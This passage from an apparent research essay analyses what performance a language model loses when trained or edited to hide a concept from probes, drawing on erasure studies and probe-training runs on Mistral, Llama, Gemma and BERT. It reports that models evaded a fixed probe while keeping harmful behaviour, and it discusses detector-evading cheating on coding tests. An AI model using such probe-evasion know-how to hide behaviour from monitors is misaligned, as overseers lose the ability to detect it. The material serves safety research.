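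To separate the damage caused by losing information from the damage caused by spoofing, Li and Janson disabled parts of GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". Researchers usually disable a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average, but Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage. No constant carries information about the sentence, so any extra damage from a worse constant must be spoofing. For the median component, the best constant caused 33% as much damage as the average and 11% as much as zeros.

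These percentages are for whole attention heads and MLP layers, not concepts, so they may not apply to scrubbing. If a third of LLaMA 7B's extra 1.04 bits came from missing information, the loss would be about 0.35 bits. Even that estimate assumes the rest of the network stays the same, but training could move the concept into a non-linear form and adapt later layers to use it, as happened in the toy network with the hidden variable.

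*LEACE* reports a small example of compensation. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, recovering 40% of the loss without changing BERT. Elazar and colleagues recovered far more when they retrained the word-prediction step after erasure, but they also gave it the correct labels for the erased concept. Their result shows that the damage came largely from losing that concept, but it can't show how well BERT would have learned to manage without it.

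The ceiling applies only to linear detectors. Hiding a concept from non-linear ones could reduce performance more, because the model has fewer ways left to encode it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured this loss on vectors from several models. Their method removes a concept over many rounds, until several kinds of non-linear classifier do little better than guessing. The best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points short of that.

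Removing gender this thoroughly from BERT's or GPT-2's vectors for the biographies noticeably reduced how well a classifier could predict professions. With vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, the reduction was mild when the eraser also had the profession labels and could try to preserve that information. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". Training against a detector resembles the case where the eraser had the labels, since the loss usually includes ordinary performance and so rewards preserving what the task needs. However, these experiments edit finished vectors that only a classifier then uses. A concept that the model's own later layers must use could be harder to hide without hurting performance.

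### What the probe-training studies lost

Training against a probe does give a model the chance to compensate. The table shows one result from each kind of run alongside the erasure figures. For the harmfulness runs, general ability is the average score on three benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

| Experiment | Detector, and what happened to it | General ability | Unwanted behaviour |
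|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | Linear probes at every layer, defeated by editing | 0.69 → 1.73 bits per byte | None tested |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, BERT | Linear probes at the last layer, defeated by editing | 94.1% → 90.2% of words right | None tested |
| ETH and Tübingen team, Mistral 7B | One fixed linear probe, evaded | 0.47 → 0.48 | Harmfulness 0.73 → 0.61 |
| ETH and Tübingen team, Mistral 7B | One updated linear probe, not evaded | 0.47 → 0.45 | Harmfulness 0.73 → 0.06 |
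| Wehner and Fritz, Gemma-3-1B | One fixed probe that chose the preferred answers, still accurate | Perplexity on Wikipedia text 37.0, against 37.2 when a text classifier chose | Toxic replies 23% → 14% |

Evading the fixed probe did not measurably reduce general ability, and most of the harmful behaviour remained. Evasion probably did not cause the modest fall in harmfulness, because a model can evade a fixed probe without changing its answers, and the team also picked the least harmful checkpoint from each run.

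With updated probes, general ability changed little, while harmful answers mostly stopped being useful. However, the table could not have shown a large loss of ability, because the team considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original benchmark average. The training curves are better evidence, since performance stayed fairly steady throughout the main harmfulness runs. But the team cut off any run whose performance fell below 80% of the original, and its most successful honesty run has usable checkpoints only up to step 24 of 30. Training for longer may reduce performance more than the chosen checkpoints show.

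The benchmarks are also small, with 285 questions for knowledge and 100 each for the other two, so a change of 0.02 in the average could easily be noise. Instruction following fell by 4 to 9 points in all six Llama runs reported in full, which looks more systematic. But it also fell with fixed probes, and by 4 or 5 points after ordinary preference training without any probe, so updating the detector can't be the whole explanation.

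### A tax on harmful answers, or changed behaviour

The collapse of the harmful answers could be interpreted in two ways. The first is that evading the probe made the answers worse. On this view, once refitting had ruled out a simple shift, the model could no longer write usable instructions without activations that the probe would catch. The pseudo-compliance and disrupted text do look like failed attempts to answer. The comparison with fixed probes also supports this interpretation, because the same models kept most of their harmfulness when there was an easy way to evade.

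On the second interpretation, the model just learned to write something else, because the loss didn't reward useful harmful answers. The soft refusals are hard to describe as damaged attempts at harmful answers, and the coherent answers in the honesty runs don't look like damaged lies.

The second interpretation fits the evidence better, mainly because newly trained linear probes could still detect the concept, so there was little hiding that could have made the model perform worse. This doesn't show that hiding would have been easy. The model may have changed its answers because it was hard to produce a harmful answer that was both useful and undetected, and we can't tell how hard from a run that never rewards such answers.

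*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that all four of the probe-trained Llama models tested gave harmful answers again after fine-tuning on benign conversations. This doesn't settle the question either, because the fine-tuning loss included no detector, and a tax applies only while the model has to satisfy one. Running the last training probe on the restored answers would help. If the probe missed them, the model could have written useful harmful answers undetected, and the tax would be close to zero. If it caught them, both interpretations would remain possible.

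The cause of the collapse in answer quality matters when training rewards the unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a coding test. If evading the detector inherently makes answers worse, cheating would bring no net reward while the detector stayed in the loss. If the answers collapsed only because nothing rewarded their quality, adding a reward could bring back competent cheating that the detector misses.

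### Measuring the tax properly

The experiment therefore has to reward a task that the model can't do without the concept. It also needs a matched task, as similar as possible, that doesn't require the concept. Suppose a model judges whether speakers are lying and, from the same transcripts, whether they are angry. Without a detector it gets 90% and 88% right. After training to hide the concept of lying, it gets 83% and 86%. The second task puts the general damage at about 2 points, which leaves roughly 5 for the tax on lie detection. (These numbers are invented.)

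*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used this kind of comparison to show that erasing grammatical structure left most other information intact. The erasure only slightly lowered a classifier's accuracy at translating single words, which hardly depends on grammar. The tasks must also be hard enough to show a loss. One of the negation tests in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* was uninformative because BERT already scored 96.3% on it.

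An experimenter must check that the concept is hidden by training fresh probes at every layer the constraint covers. Otherwise, the measured performance loss may come from a failed attempt to hide it. The equivalent of random erasure would be a run against an updated detector for an irrelevant concept, which would show how much the extra loss term lowers performance by itself. A concept can also be partly hidden. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains separate erasers at several strengths, then fits one classifier to detect what remains of the concept and another to do the task. The same design would suit a language model, with several penalty weights instead of one, and would show how much performance is lost with each further drop in a fresh probe's AUROC.

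To measure how much evading a detector lowers a model's task performance, training has to continue with the detector in place until performance stops improving. A comparison run without the detector should last just as long. Fifty steps are enough to show that answers change, but a model that must rebuild how it represents a concept may need thousands. If the task score is still rising when training ends, the gap between the two runs probably overstates the drop.

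Finally, a test would need several model sizes, because existing results conflict on how the cost changes with size. In the LLaMA models, the loss from scrubbing part of speech grew from 1.04 bits at 7 billion parameters to 1.34 at 30 billion, while the Pythia models showed no steady pattern. Akbari and colleagues found the opposite, a lower cost in more capable models. Both results could be right if larger models depend more on a concept's present form and are also better at finding another one. In that case, only Akbari's result would be very informative about a model with time to adapt. The probe-training runs in the table used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Training several sizes from one family to the point of recovery would show whether the cost shrinks as models improve.
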